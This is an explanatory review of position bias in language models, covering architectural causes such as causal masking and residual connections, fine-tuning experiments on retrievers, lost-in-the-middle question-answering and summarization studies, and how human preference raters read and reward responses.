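Salvatore and colleagues also found evidence that attention sinks produce primacy in GPT-2 and Llama. A transformer uses attention to bring information from other tokens into the representation of the current one, giving each of those tokens a weight. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a very large share of the weight even when it means little. When the researchers disabled layers in which the first token received more than 80 percent of the attention on average, free recall got worse, most of all for the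 first noun, and the U-shape disappeared from the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks. Running span did not change significantly. Disrupting attention to other positions hurt recall only near those positions. The models seem to use the first token as an anchor for going through a whole list, and to rely on something else to recall the last few items.

In a version closer to language modelling than the lists of random nouns, the models saw a list of symbols followed by a short excerpt from it, and had to continue the excerpt. Mixing excerpts from anywhere in the list with excerpts from near the end produced the U-shape again, although it was much shallower in the Llama model. These experiments show that two simple demands are enough to create the pattern. Salvatore and colleagues didn't measure how often each demand occurs in real pretraining text, so it remains a hypothesis that the same demands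 cause the bias in commercial models.

### What an untrained transformer favours

The architectural explanation starts with causal masking. In each layer of a transformer, attention gives every token a new representation, built from a weighted average of the representations available to it. In a model that generates text, only the token itself and earlier tokens are available. Developers mask later tokens because the model learns by predicting the next token and could otherwise copy it.

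This restriction gives early tokens an advantage that grows with every layer. Suppose the text is "Tarnford closes its pool," each word is one token, and attention is uniform, so each new representation is a plain average of the word and those before it. After one layer, "Tarnford" contains only itself, since nothing comes before it. "Closes" is half "Tarnford" and half itself, "its" is one third each of the first three words, and "pool" is one quarter each of all four.

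In the second layer, the representation of "pool" is the average of those four mixtures. "Tarnford" is in all of them, so its share is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = \tfrac{25}{48},$$

or 52 percent. "Pool" itself is in only one of the mixtures and makes up a quarter of it, so its share is 1/16, or 6 percent. All four words had equal shares after the first layer, and nothing about their meaning has entered the calculation. The last token matters most here because the model predicts the next word from it.

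Adding layers increases the imbalance, raising the share of "Tarnford" from 72 percent after three layers to 99.7 percent after ten. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved more generally that in a network made only of causally masked attention, the first token's share approaches 100 percent as the number of layers grows, even when attention is not uniform. They also connected this to attention sinks, which tend to form on the tokens that can influence every other token, directly or through intermediate ones.

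Real models with dozens of layers don't depend that heavily on their first token, partly because they have residual connections, which add each layer's output to the token's existing representation. Suppose each layer in the Tarnford example keeps half of the old representation and takes the other half from attention. The table shows each word's share of the final representation of "pool."

| | Tarnford | closes | its | pool |
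|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers, attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, half residual | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

The bottom row is a small version of the U-shape. "Tarnford" gains because it enters through all the other words, and "pool" gains because part of its own representation passes straight through both layers. The words in between have less of either advantage.

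Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, proved in March that the same thing happens in a simplified transformer of any depth before training. With random weights, the model has no basis for preferring one earlier token to another, so attention is uniform on average, as in the example. Let M be the table of these uniform weights, I the table that leaves every token unchanged, and α the share that comes from attention. One layer is then

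$$N = (1-\alpha)I + \alpha M,$$

and the bottom row of N multiplied by itself H times gives the influence of each position on the last token after H layers. For a long text without residual connections, the influence at a point x, measured as a fraction of the text's length, is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

where the average over the whole text is 1. With two layers, this is 2.3 a tenth of the way in, 0.69 at the halfway point and 0.11 nine tenths of the way in. With ten layers, it is about 99 a thousandth of the way in, and about a ten-millionth at the halfway point. Residual connections raise the middle from this very low level and add a spike at the last token.

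Chowdhury checked the result on an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer language model. He measured how much the output at the last token changed when each of 2,048 input tokens changed slightly. The predicted and measured influence ranked the positions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Influence kept the same U-shape, lowest in the middle, when he removed the model's rotary position encoding, which represents how far apart two tokens are. Many researchers had blamed that encoding for the neglect of the middle.

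The pretrained version of the model also had a U-shape. The most influential position had roughly 100 times the influence of the least influential one before training, and roughly 1,000 times afterwards. Chowdhury concludes that ordinary pretraining doesn't overcome the architecture. He suggests that the training signal from the middle positions is also weaker, so the model is slower to learn to use them. I don't think the comparison establishes his conclusion. If ordinary text also rewards attention to the start and the end, as Salvatore and colleagues propose, training on it would preserve or deepen the U-shape whatever the architecture had contributed. To separate the effect of the text from that of the architecture, someone would have to pretrain the same model on text that doesn't reward attention to the start and the end.

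In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) tested similar mathematics on larger pretrained models. If the share that comes from attention were half in every layer of the Tarnford example, "Tarnford" would reach 87 percent after ten layers and the U-shape would disappear. The researchers therefore measured this share layer by layer in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, and used it to predict how much each position influences the output. On average, the predicted influence lay 9 percent of the text's length away from the measured influence, compared with 62 percent for a prediction from attention alone.

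The match is close, but training had already shaped the attention shares that went into it, so Chowdhury objects that the result can't separate architecture from learning. Both theories also describe influence, which is how much the output changes when an input token changes, whereas lost in the middle concerns correct answers. A model could be less sensitive to the middle of a document and still find a fact there when asked. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between influence and correct answers to future work, and Chowdhury doesn't claim to measure retrieval.

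Causal masking and residual connections make the U-shape possible, but whether it appears after training depends on the weights. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, give two examples of networks that lack part of it. If a network with causal masking learns weights that multiply the output of attention by zero, early tokens gain no advantage. A network whose residual connections pass every token through unchanged has no recency bias if its training loss counts every position equally.

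### Testing the explanations against each other

Primacy in encoders is hard to explain by architecture alone. Encoders have no causal masking, so the calculation with "Tarnford" doesn't apply to them, but Yu and colleagues cite several studies in which encoder retrievers strongly favoured the beginnings of documents. Many retrievers are trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries whose relevant passages are mostly near the start, and one of the earlier studies found that this training strengthened a preference that was already there. Some encoders take the document's vector from a special token at the very beginning, which might explain the preference, but when Yu and colleagues tried four ways of forming the vector in ModernBERT-base, the preference followed the training data each time.

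Fine-tuning can also reverse a tendency that a model already has. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-0.6B relied mostly on the end of a document. Removing the last third changed the document's vector by 0.102, while removing the first third changed it by 0.014. After training on beginnings, removing the first third changed the vector by 0.257, and removing the last third changed it by 0.029. The initial tendencies were weak compared with those after fine-tuning. In ModernBERT-base, the similarity between a document's vector and those of its ten segments varied by 0.032 before fine-tuning and by 0.259 after training on beginnings.

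Some of the models' initial tendencies survived fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues moved the relevant evidence through ten positions in documents from MS MARCO and measured how close each document's vector was to the query's. With GPT-2-medium, the match was closest when the evidence was in the last position, whether the model had trained on evidence at the beginning, middle or end. Only balanced training changed this. TinyLlama-NoPE matched best with evidence at the beginning even after it had trained on evidence in the middle. Both models still ranked documents best on SQuAD-PosQ when the answer was near the position they had trained on, so the remaining tendency was too weak to determine the ranking on that test.

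A model can learn a positional preference from data only if its architecture lets it tell positions apart. An encoder such as BERT-base does this with position embeddings, which are numbers added to each token according to its place in the text. When Yu and colleagues set these embeddings to zero and repeated the fine-tuning, the preferences for beginnings and ends disappeared, although the model could still retrieve documents. A model with causal masking doesn't need explicit position embeddings, because each token has a different number of tokens before it. TinyLlama-NoPE has no position encoding, but it still learned to favour whichever part of the document its training questions were about.

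Wu and colleagues come closest to varying both training data and architecture in one experiment. They trained small attention-only networks to read eight labeled items, followed by a query that matched one of them, and give the matching item's label. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, the networks still did better with early items, and more so when they had more layers, so the architecture produced a bias that the data didn't contain. When the match was always either first or last, networks with position encodings did well at both ends and worse in the middle. No other training distribution they tried produced that pattern. A causally masked network without position encodings learned only the preference for the first position, even though the training data favored the last position equally.

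This last result seems to conflict with TinyLlama-NoPE, which learned to favour the ends of documents despite having no position encoding. This is probably because the retriever takes a document's vector from its final token, which gives the end a special role it didn't have in Wu and colleagues' network.

The explanations differ most on recency. In Chowdhury's theory, residual connections create it before training begins. But that advantage belongs only to the last token, while lost in the middle concerns whole documents near the end of a long input. Chowdhury found that the pretrained model had spread the advantage over the final 10 to 15 percent of the text, so the broader recency appeared only with training. The GPT-2 models that Salvatore and colleagues trained on free recall also have residual connections, but they showed primacy without clear recency until they were trained on running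 span, which favours the end. I think the evidence favours data as the main cause of recency. For primacy, left-to-right processing gives early tokens an advantage even when the data are balanced, and data that favour beginnings can produce the same preference without that advantage.

### From small retrievers to generative models

The retriever experiment is the strongest evidence that data control the direction of position bias, but a retriever's task is harder than a chat model's in one respect. A retriever has to compress a document into a vector before the query is available, so it can't use the query to decide which parts to keep. A chat model processes the question and the document together, so attention can pick out the relevant sentence wherever it is. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that search models that process the query and document together are much less sensitive to position,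 which is why they chose such models to filter their questions. However, they also cite an earlier study in which models of this kind learned a preference for early answers from training data with the same bias.

Three of the training sets also put every answer in the same third of the document, whereas ordinary text favours some positions without excluding the others, so the experiment doesn't show how strong a preference milder imbalances would cause. None of the studies discussed here pretrained a large generative model on text with its positional patterns removed, which would be the most direct test.

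Some indirect evidence comes from larger models. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4 performs almost equally well at every position in English, even without a reasoning step, so a model can generate text from left to right without large differences in accuracy between positions. They also found that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters was nearly even across positions in English but clearly uneven in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. The architecture is the same in every language, so it can't explain that difference by itself. Differences in how much the model learned from each language are a more likely cause, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

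A retriever's bias can also affect a generative model that has none of its own. Yu and colleagues used their fine-tuned retrievers to choose one passage for each question, and had Qwen3-8B answer from it. They scored the answers out of 100 by word overlap with the correct answers. With the retriever trained on beginnings, the score was 52 when the answer was in the first 100 characters of its passage and 29 when it came after the first 500. With the balanced retriever, the scores were 48 and 45. Qwen3-8B had the same instructions in both cases, and did worse on late answers because the retriever more often failed to give it the right passage.

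In the retriever experiment, about 41,000 training examples were enough to reverse a positional bias left by pretraining. Preference tuning can therefore still change a model's positional bias, though its effect would probably be weaker, because every example in the retriever experiment rewarded attention to a particular part of the document. A rater's choice between two summaries also depends on their style, length and accuracy, and favours one part of the source only to the extent that the preferred summary draws on it.

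## How much position bias do current models show?

When a question has one correct answer, most large models now do almost equally well wherever the answer appears in the input. In summarization, the order of the sources clearly affects the summary in some experiments and seems to make no difference in others, partly because the researchers measured different things.

### The original experiment

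The best-known evidence comes from *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer in a Wikipedia paragraph. They gave the model each question with 10, 20 or 30 short passages, only one of which contained the answer. A search system picked the other passages, choosing those that looked most relevant but lacked the answer. For the question of who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, these included a passage about Maria Goeppert Mayer, a later winner. The researchers then moved the answer passage around the list and counted how often the model's output contained the correct answer.

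| Percent correct, by place of the answer passage among 20 | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1 percent of the questions correctly with no passages, using what it had learned in training. It did worse than that when it received 20 passages with the answer in the tenth or fifteenth. The passages weren't too difficult for it, since it got 88.3 percent right when it received only the one with the answer.

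The U-shaped curve that made the paper famous comes mostly from GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose scores at its best and worst positions differ by 22 points. The gaps for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct are only 4 to 5 points. LongChat-13B is strongly biased toward the start, and its performance barely recovers at the end.

The U-shape remained when Liu, Lin and colleagues shuffled the other passages and said in the prompt that the order was random. They tested this because search engines list the most relevant results first, which might give a model good reason to favour early passages. Scores fell slightly when the answer came first and rose slightly elsewhere. GPT-4 was more accurate than the other models but also showed the U-shape. Larger models did not always have less bias. The smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, favoured only the end of the input, while the versions with 13 and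 70 billion showed the U-shape.

### Question answering in 2026

In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported a similar test of eight newer models, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion). They also used 20 documents per question and put the answer in the same five places, with 500 questions each in English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. In a second task, they used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, and moved each question's correct option through positions A, B, C and D. This task is closer to a test of slot position than of source position, because the model is comparing rival answers.

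The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst position. None of these results come from the models' long-reasoning modes, though for the "step by step" column the models were told to do some reasoning before answering.

| Model | Multiple choice, direct answer | Multiple choice, step by step | 20 documents, English | 20 documents, average of four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
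| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6T) | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that severe bias mainly affects models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-1.7B's score dropped by 56.9 points when the correct option moved from A to B in a prompt with five worked examples. With documents, though, only that smallest model has an unusually large gap, and Qwen3-8B has the same average gap as DeepSeek-V4, which is 200 times its size. Large models can also have large gaps outside English. On Chinese multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even when it reasoned step by step.

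A gap of 2 points is about ten questions out of 500. With five positions to compare, chance alone would produce some gap even in an unbiased model. But most models did somewhat better with the answer at the start or end than in the middle, so a mild U-shaped bias probably remains.

GPT-5.2's 2.1 points came from an easier test than GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22. Li and colleagues filled the list with random documents, while the 2023 models had to pick the answer out of passages chosen for their relevance. When Liu, Lin and colleagues tried random passages, every model became more accurate, although position still affected their accuracy. Some of the improvement since 2023 may therefore come from the change of test.

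Reasoning before answering usually reduced position bias. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut Qwen3-235B's multiple-choice gap from 12.1 points to 2.7, but it didn't change GPT-5.2's gap and slightly raised DeepSeek-V3.2's. Li and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in thinking mode, where the model writes out a long chain of reasoning first. Accuracy became more even across document positions, and they describe thinking models as nearly immune to position bias. That is a broad claim to make from two models by one developer. Thinking also takes more time and computation, and it lowered DeepSeek-V4's multiple-choice score.

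To see why thinking helps, Li and colleagues examined 65 document questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. Without thinking, the model failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38 percent of them and overlooked the most relevant document in another 28 percent. They found no clear reason for the rest. Thinking might also help because a model that writes down a relevant passage while reasoning has a copy of it just before its answer, wherever the original was.

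These results apply to fairly short inputs. In the 2023 experiment, 20 passages came to about 3,000 tokens. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens, with the fact at six evenly spaced depths, and found a different pattern. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. The models in that test are now old, and GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 are dated too, though less so. The best models at the end of 2026 may well have smaller gaps than any in the table.

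### Summaries by earlier chat models

Unlike a question, a request for a summary doesn't specify what information to look for, so the model has to select what is important. There is usually no single correct summary to check the output against, so researchers have to measure bias another way.

Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024), in *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared which parts of an article models and people draw on when summarizing it. They matched each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the article and recorded which tenth of the article that sentence was in. They measured bias as the distance between the model's distribution over the tenths and that of the human-written summaries. Suppose human summaries take half their sentences from the first tenth and half from the sixth, while a model takes all of its sentences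 from the first. Half of the model's sentences would have to move five places to match, so the distance is 2.5.

GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-13B had little bias by this measure on CNN/Daily Mail, another news collection and Reddit posts. On XSum, where summaries are only a sentence or two long, all the models drew much more on the opening than the human summaries did. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that a model writing such a short summary tends to pick one early sentence. But the comparison with human summaries is unreliable for XSum, because its references are the articles' original first sentences, not summaries of the remaining text given to the model.

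The low scores on the other news collections also need careful interpretation. Human summaries of news draw heavily on the lead, so a model that always copied the lead would score as nearly unbiased. The measure can show a mismatch with human habits, but testing whether the model would follow the main news requires moving that news elsewhere in the article.

In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) tested whether source documents support what summaries say. They matched each summary sentence to the document that supported it best, then averaged the support scores by document position. In four of six collections, most models were less faithful to documents in the middle than to those at either end. These scores don't measure how much space each document gets, so a summary could mention the middle document only once and still be faithful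 to it.

They also tested GPT-4o by moving the most important documents to the start, middle or end. The table shows how faithful the summaries were, out of 100. For PubMed and ArXiv, the "documents" are sections of one scientific paper.

| Collection | Words of input | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiXScience | 805 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| PubMed | 2,850 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
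| MultiNews | 4,926 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| ArXiv | 5,826 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| SummHay | 87,913 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Document order hardly mattered in the three collections with about 3,000 to 6,000 words. In SummHay, which has 100 documents per summary, moving the important documents from the start to the end raised the score by 22 points. This fits the preference for later material that *HELMET* found in long inputs.

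An automatic checker produced all these scores. When Wan and colleagues compared it with human judgements of faithfulness, it agreed 63 percent of the time, on a measure where guessing would score 50 percent. A poor checker is unlikely to explain a difference of 22 points, but a difference of 1 or 2 points means very little.

### Does the order of the sources matter?

Ma (2025) tested this directly in a more recent experiment, *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*. Ma put together 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, with one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote a neutral overview of each set in all six possible orders, so each article appeared twice in each position.

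Ma compared each overview with its three articles using BERTScore, which matches words by meaning and so credits paraphrase. Overviews were closer to whichever article came first. For articles supporting abortion rights, similarity was 0.038 higher when they came first than when they came second, and 0.028 higher than when they came third. For the other two kinds of article, the differences were between 0.021 and 0.028. Similarity didn't differ reliably between second and third place, so Ma found no advantage to coming last.

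The effect is modest, with position accounting for about 4 to 7 percent of the variation in similarity. Position had no significant effect on ROUGE-L, which counts shared wording, or on SummaC, which estimates whether an article supports the overview. Ma's explanation is that the model adopts the first article's vocabulary and line of argument without copying its sentences. That is plausible, but BERTScore could also be picking up differences in style that few readers would notice. The experiment covers one model and one topic.

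In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (April 2026), Huang, Maab and Yamagishi came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that position bias is no longer a severe problem. They had 13 open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, summarize news coverage of 181 events. Each event had articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They tried a random order, then put an article of each leaning first in turn. ROUGE-1 scores usually differed by less than 0.02 between orders. They also compared each fixed order with the random one on five measures of political fairness, and found no significant difference in any of 195 statistical tests.

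The two results conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues report quality for each order as ROUGE scores, and Ma didn't find a significant effect with ROUGE-L either. They also combine the scores for each model and order into one, which can hide a shift from one article to another. Suppose a summary always has a similarity of 0.40 to whichever article comes first and 0.37 to each of the other two. The average is 0.38 in every order, so it doesn't show the first article's advantage.

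Their fairness tests have a similar weakness. One measure, the gap between the most and least represented political leanings, doesn't show which leaning is favored. A summary that is half left-wing and a quarter each centrist and right-wing gets the same score as one that is half right-wing and a quarter each centrist and left-wing. The random order is also a poor baseline for detecting a preference for the first article, because it still puts one article first.

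One of the five measures, which compares the political mix of the summary with that of its sources, would probably have caught a large shift. Most of the Gemma and Llama models leaned right even when their sources were balanced. If these models strongly favoured the first article, their summaries should have matched the sources more closely when a left-leaning article came first and less closely when a right-leaning one did, but the scores barely changed. A large effect of order therefore seems unlikely in those models, though an effect as small as Ma's could have gone unnoticed. The two studies also tested different models, so Gemini 2.5 Flash may be more sensitive to order. Scoring the summaries from Huang and colleagues article by article would help to show which explanation is right.

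In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) kept separate scores for each position, though with videos. In June 2026 they gave nine models two or four short videos at a time and asked for a separate summary of each. They rotated the order so that every video appeared in every position, and measured how much of a human-written reference each summary covered. They report two numbers, one for whether coverage favours earlier or later videos and one for whether it is worse in the middle. A model that covers both ends equally well but the middle worse would look unbiased on the first number alone.

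The models showed no general preference for early or late videos. With pairs of short household videos, GPT-5.4 covered the first about 35 percent better than the second, while Gemini 3.1 Pro covered the second about 44 percent better than the first. With four videos of the same kind, both preferences almost disappeared. Each setting had only 27 groups of videos, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

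Weakness in the middle was more consistent, at least among the smaller models. The seven open models covered the two middle videos less well than the outer two in 33 of 42 comparisons. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 5 of 12, about what we'd expect if they had no such weakness. When Xu and colleagues asked for six sentences per video instead of four, the middle videos fell further behind in the setting they report in detail, because the extra information went mainly to the outer ones.

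### Finding a fact and weighing it

A model that can find a fact anywhere in its input may still favor some positions when it writes a summary, because a strong enough cue can hide a positional preference. Real models don't keep a tally of points, but suppose one scored the sentences of the second Tarnford version by importance, giving 5 points to the pool closure near the end and 4.5 to the heating bill near the start, and then added 1 point to early sentences. When asked what the council voted for, it adds another 10 points to the sentence that answers the question, so it easily finds the closure. When asked for a one-sentence summary, it has no such cue, so it picks the heating bill, which scores 5.5 to the closure's 5.

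The bias in this example matters only when two pieces of content are about equally important. Ma's three articles met that condition by design, since they were similar in length and topic and the prompt asked for fair treatment of each. A position effect is more likely to appear there than in an article with one obvious main point.

Liu, Lin and colleagues found an early sign that finding information and using it are separate abilities. They gave models a long list of paired random codes and asked for the partner of one code. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo got 45.6 percent right when the pair was in the worst position for that model. When the researchers stated the wanted code both before and after the list, the same model made no mistakes, even with 300 pairs. In question answering, stating the question both before and after the passages barely changed the U-shape. Knowing in advance what to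 look for was enough to find an exact match, but not to judge which of 20 similar passages to rely on.

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) draws a related distinction between tests with a planted fact, where everything else is a distraction, and tests that require combining information from the whole input. Summarization is closer to the second kind. The paper also warns against treating the middle of the input as dispensable, since a model can have trouble using it and still depend on it.

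Progress at finding facts still removes one cause of biased summaries, because a model that can't use the middle of its input when asked about it is unlikely to weigh the middle properly in a summary. Reasoning first might also help with summaries, for example if the model lists each document's main points before choosing among them. However, in the video results, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a small model that reasons before it answers, still covered the middle videos less well in five of its six comparisons.

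A better relocation test would list the facts in a set of documents, have the model summarize the documents in different orders, and check which facts each summary includes. A model would pass if the order had little effect on how often it included each fact. It could still give more space to the documents that matter more.

A model could pass this test and still let source position affect the order of its summary. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In all five collections, the models followed the order of the source more closely than the human writers did. Information from the start of a document therefore tends to come early in the summary, where a rater who doesn't read to the end is most likely to see it.

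## Which parts of a text do human raters read and reward?

Human raters read the opening of a response more thoroughly than its end. They may also reward a good opening more than a good ending, but this is much less certain, because recording where raters look doesn't show what would have changed their choice.

The order in which people hear information affects how they judge it. In 1946, Solomon Asch read people a list of adjectives describing a person, starting with "intelligent" and "industrious" and ending with "stubborn" and "envious." These listeners formed a better impression of the person than those who heard the list in reverse. Order also affects memory. When people hear a list of words and then try to recall it, they do best with the first few and the last few, which is known as the serial position effect.

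Neither Asch's finding nor the memory experiments show how someone compares two texts on a screen. Asch's listeners heard each word once, in a fixed order, and judged only one person. In memory experiments, the list is gone by the time people recall it. A rater has both responses in view and can start with either, skip what looks unimportant, and go back to check a detail.

### What raters skip

Most preference datasets contain only the raters' final choices. To also record how raters read, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred all the text on the screen and had raters move the mouse over it to reveal it. Their dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs of responses from a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant. Three people judged each pair, and each of the 300 participants judged ten pairs. The responses averaged about 136 words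 and the prompts 84. The researchers randomized which response appeared on the left.

A word counted as read if the mouse stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By that measure, raters read 55 percent of the words in the responses and 59 percent of those in the prompts. These percentages understate how closely the raters read, because people barely pause on words like "a" and "the" even when reading carefully.

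Raters skipped more as a response went on, so most of the skipped words were near the end. They rarely skipped anything at the beginning except the label "Assistant:". On average, they skipped 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. These averages must use a narrower definition of skipping, since reading 55 percent of a 136-word response would leave about 60 words unread. The comparison between chosen and rejected responses is therefore more informative than the counts themselves.

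In 54 percent of trials, raters returned to the prompt or one of the responses after spending at least a second elsewhere. They re-read the chosen response in 38.4 percent of trials, the rejected response in 25.4 percent and the prompt in 26.1 percent, although the paper's abstract describes returning to the prompt as rare. Among raters who re-read anything, 74 percent went back to their chosen response last, which looks like a final check before submitting.

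Skipping text was not associated with disagreement between raters. Pairs of raters who agreed had read 58 percent of the words, and pairs who disagreed had read 57 percent. This is only partly reassuring, because if all three raters skip the last paragraph, they can agree and still miss the same error. Raters who went back and forth between the two responses disagreed more often, probably because those responses were harder to compare.

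The method may exaggerate skipping, because uncovering text with a mouse is slower than ordinary reading. Some participants in a pilot study complained about this, but others said that seeing only a little text at a time helped them concentrate, so the interface could also have made some people read more carefully.

### Gaze and mouse movements during chats

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) left the text visible and tracked people's eyes through their webcams. The dataset contains 1,336 chats by 59 people. Each person chose a topic, asked at least three questions about it, and either rated one model's answers or compared answers from two models side by side. The website recorded gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second.

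On average, people gave more attention to the early part of a response than to the rest, but the pattern depended heavily on length. They reached the end of short responses quickly and then looked back over the text, so a large share of their attention fell on the end. With longer responses, they spent more time on the early part and advanced more slowly. Long responses also overflowed their text boxes, so some of the attention to openings may reflect what was visible without scrolling.

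People looked most at the opening words of the right-hand response, but around the middle of the top lines in the left-hand one, which they also read faster. Chang and colleagues conclude that the layout changes where people look, but measurement error could explain part of the difference. If the webcam estimates erred towards the middle of the screen, the recorded gaze would shift right in the left-hand box and left in the right-hand box, which is roughly the pattern in the data.

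People also varied widely around these averages. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the response.

Chang and colleagues then tested whether reading behaviour could predict which response a person would prefer. Reward models that received only the text were right about 55 percent of the time (guessing would score 50). A model that also used gaze and mouse movements reached 64 percent. This figure is probably a little high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using the same data they tested on. Without that selection, the model scored 61 percent.

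Mouse movements helped predict preferences more than gaze did, especially for long responses. Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to tune eight small language models with DPO, and had another model score the results out of 10. Predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, while predictions that added mouse movements raised it by 0.35. Including gaze as well reduced the gain to 0.19.

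### From attention to preference

How far someone had read in a response was one of the best predictors of whether they would prefer it. Chang and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to finish responses they like. In PreferRead, too, raters skipped less of the response they chose and went back to it more often. In both cases, preference may have influenced reading at least as much as reading influenced preference, since raters have little reason to finish a response they have already decided against.

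It can be sensible for a rater to stop reading early. If a user asks how to reverse a list in Python and one response explains how to sort it, the rater can reject that response after a sentence, because the rest is unlikely to matter. Skipping the end is a problem when reading it would have changed the rater's choice, for example when a summary starts well but finishes with an invented fact.

A sentence's influence on raters' choices depends on how often they read it and how much it matters to them when they do, so a sentence they read less often can have more influence. Suppose raters read the first sentence of a response, a polite introduction, 95 percent of the time, and the last sentence, which gives the recommendation the user asked for, 60 percent of the time. If an error in the introduction changes the choice of 20 percent of the raters who read it, it changes 19 percent of all choices.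 If an error in the recommendation changes the choice of 50 percent of the raters who read it, it changes 30 percent of all choices.

A relocation test for response position would put the same error early in one version of a response and late in another, show each version to different raters, and compare how often each version is chosen. The error would have to be equally serious in both places, and the response would have to make sense either way. Neither PreferRead nor the gaze study includes such a test, so they can't show whether raters punish early errors more than late ones.

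Some evidence suggests that raters' general impression of a response affects their more specific judgements. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check responses for errors, including some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. The workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although a mismatched prompt doesn't make a response false or inconsistent with itself. Hosking and colleagues suspect that the workers' first impression influenced their other judgements. This resembles Asch's result, but the whole response was off topic, so the experiment doesn't show that its opening created the impression.

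### The first response or the second

Slot position is easier to test, because the researcher only has to swap the two responses. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, present each pair in both orders and count a judgement as biased if the judge picks the first response both times, or the last both times. A judge guessing at random would pick the first response both times in a quarter of pairs, and the last both times in another quarter. Establishing a bias therefore requires a clear excess in one direction, not just a single inconsistent answer.

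Good direct measurements of slot bias in people who compare model responses are hard to find, but those available suggest that it is small. De Langis and colleagues found that their raters favoured neither the first nor the second response. With nearly 3,000 judgements, they would probably have detected a split as small as 53 to 47. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of human and machine evaluators in several languages, repeated a random 10 percent of its comparisons with the options swapped. The human judgements were more than 90 percent consistent on average and did not lean towards either option, so position can't have decided many of them.

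In a larger dataset, raters chose the second response more often than the first, but the cause is unclear. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected judgements from three to five people on each pair of responses. Overall, raters preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of pairs and the first in 36.5 percent, with no clear preference in the rest. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since more than 7,000 pairs had a clear preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the response read later may make a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. They can't tell which, because they didn't show the same pairs in the opposite order.

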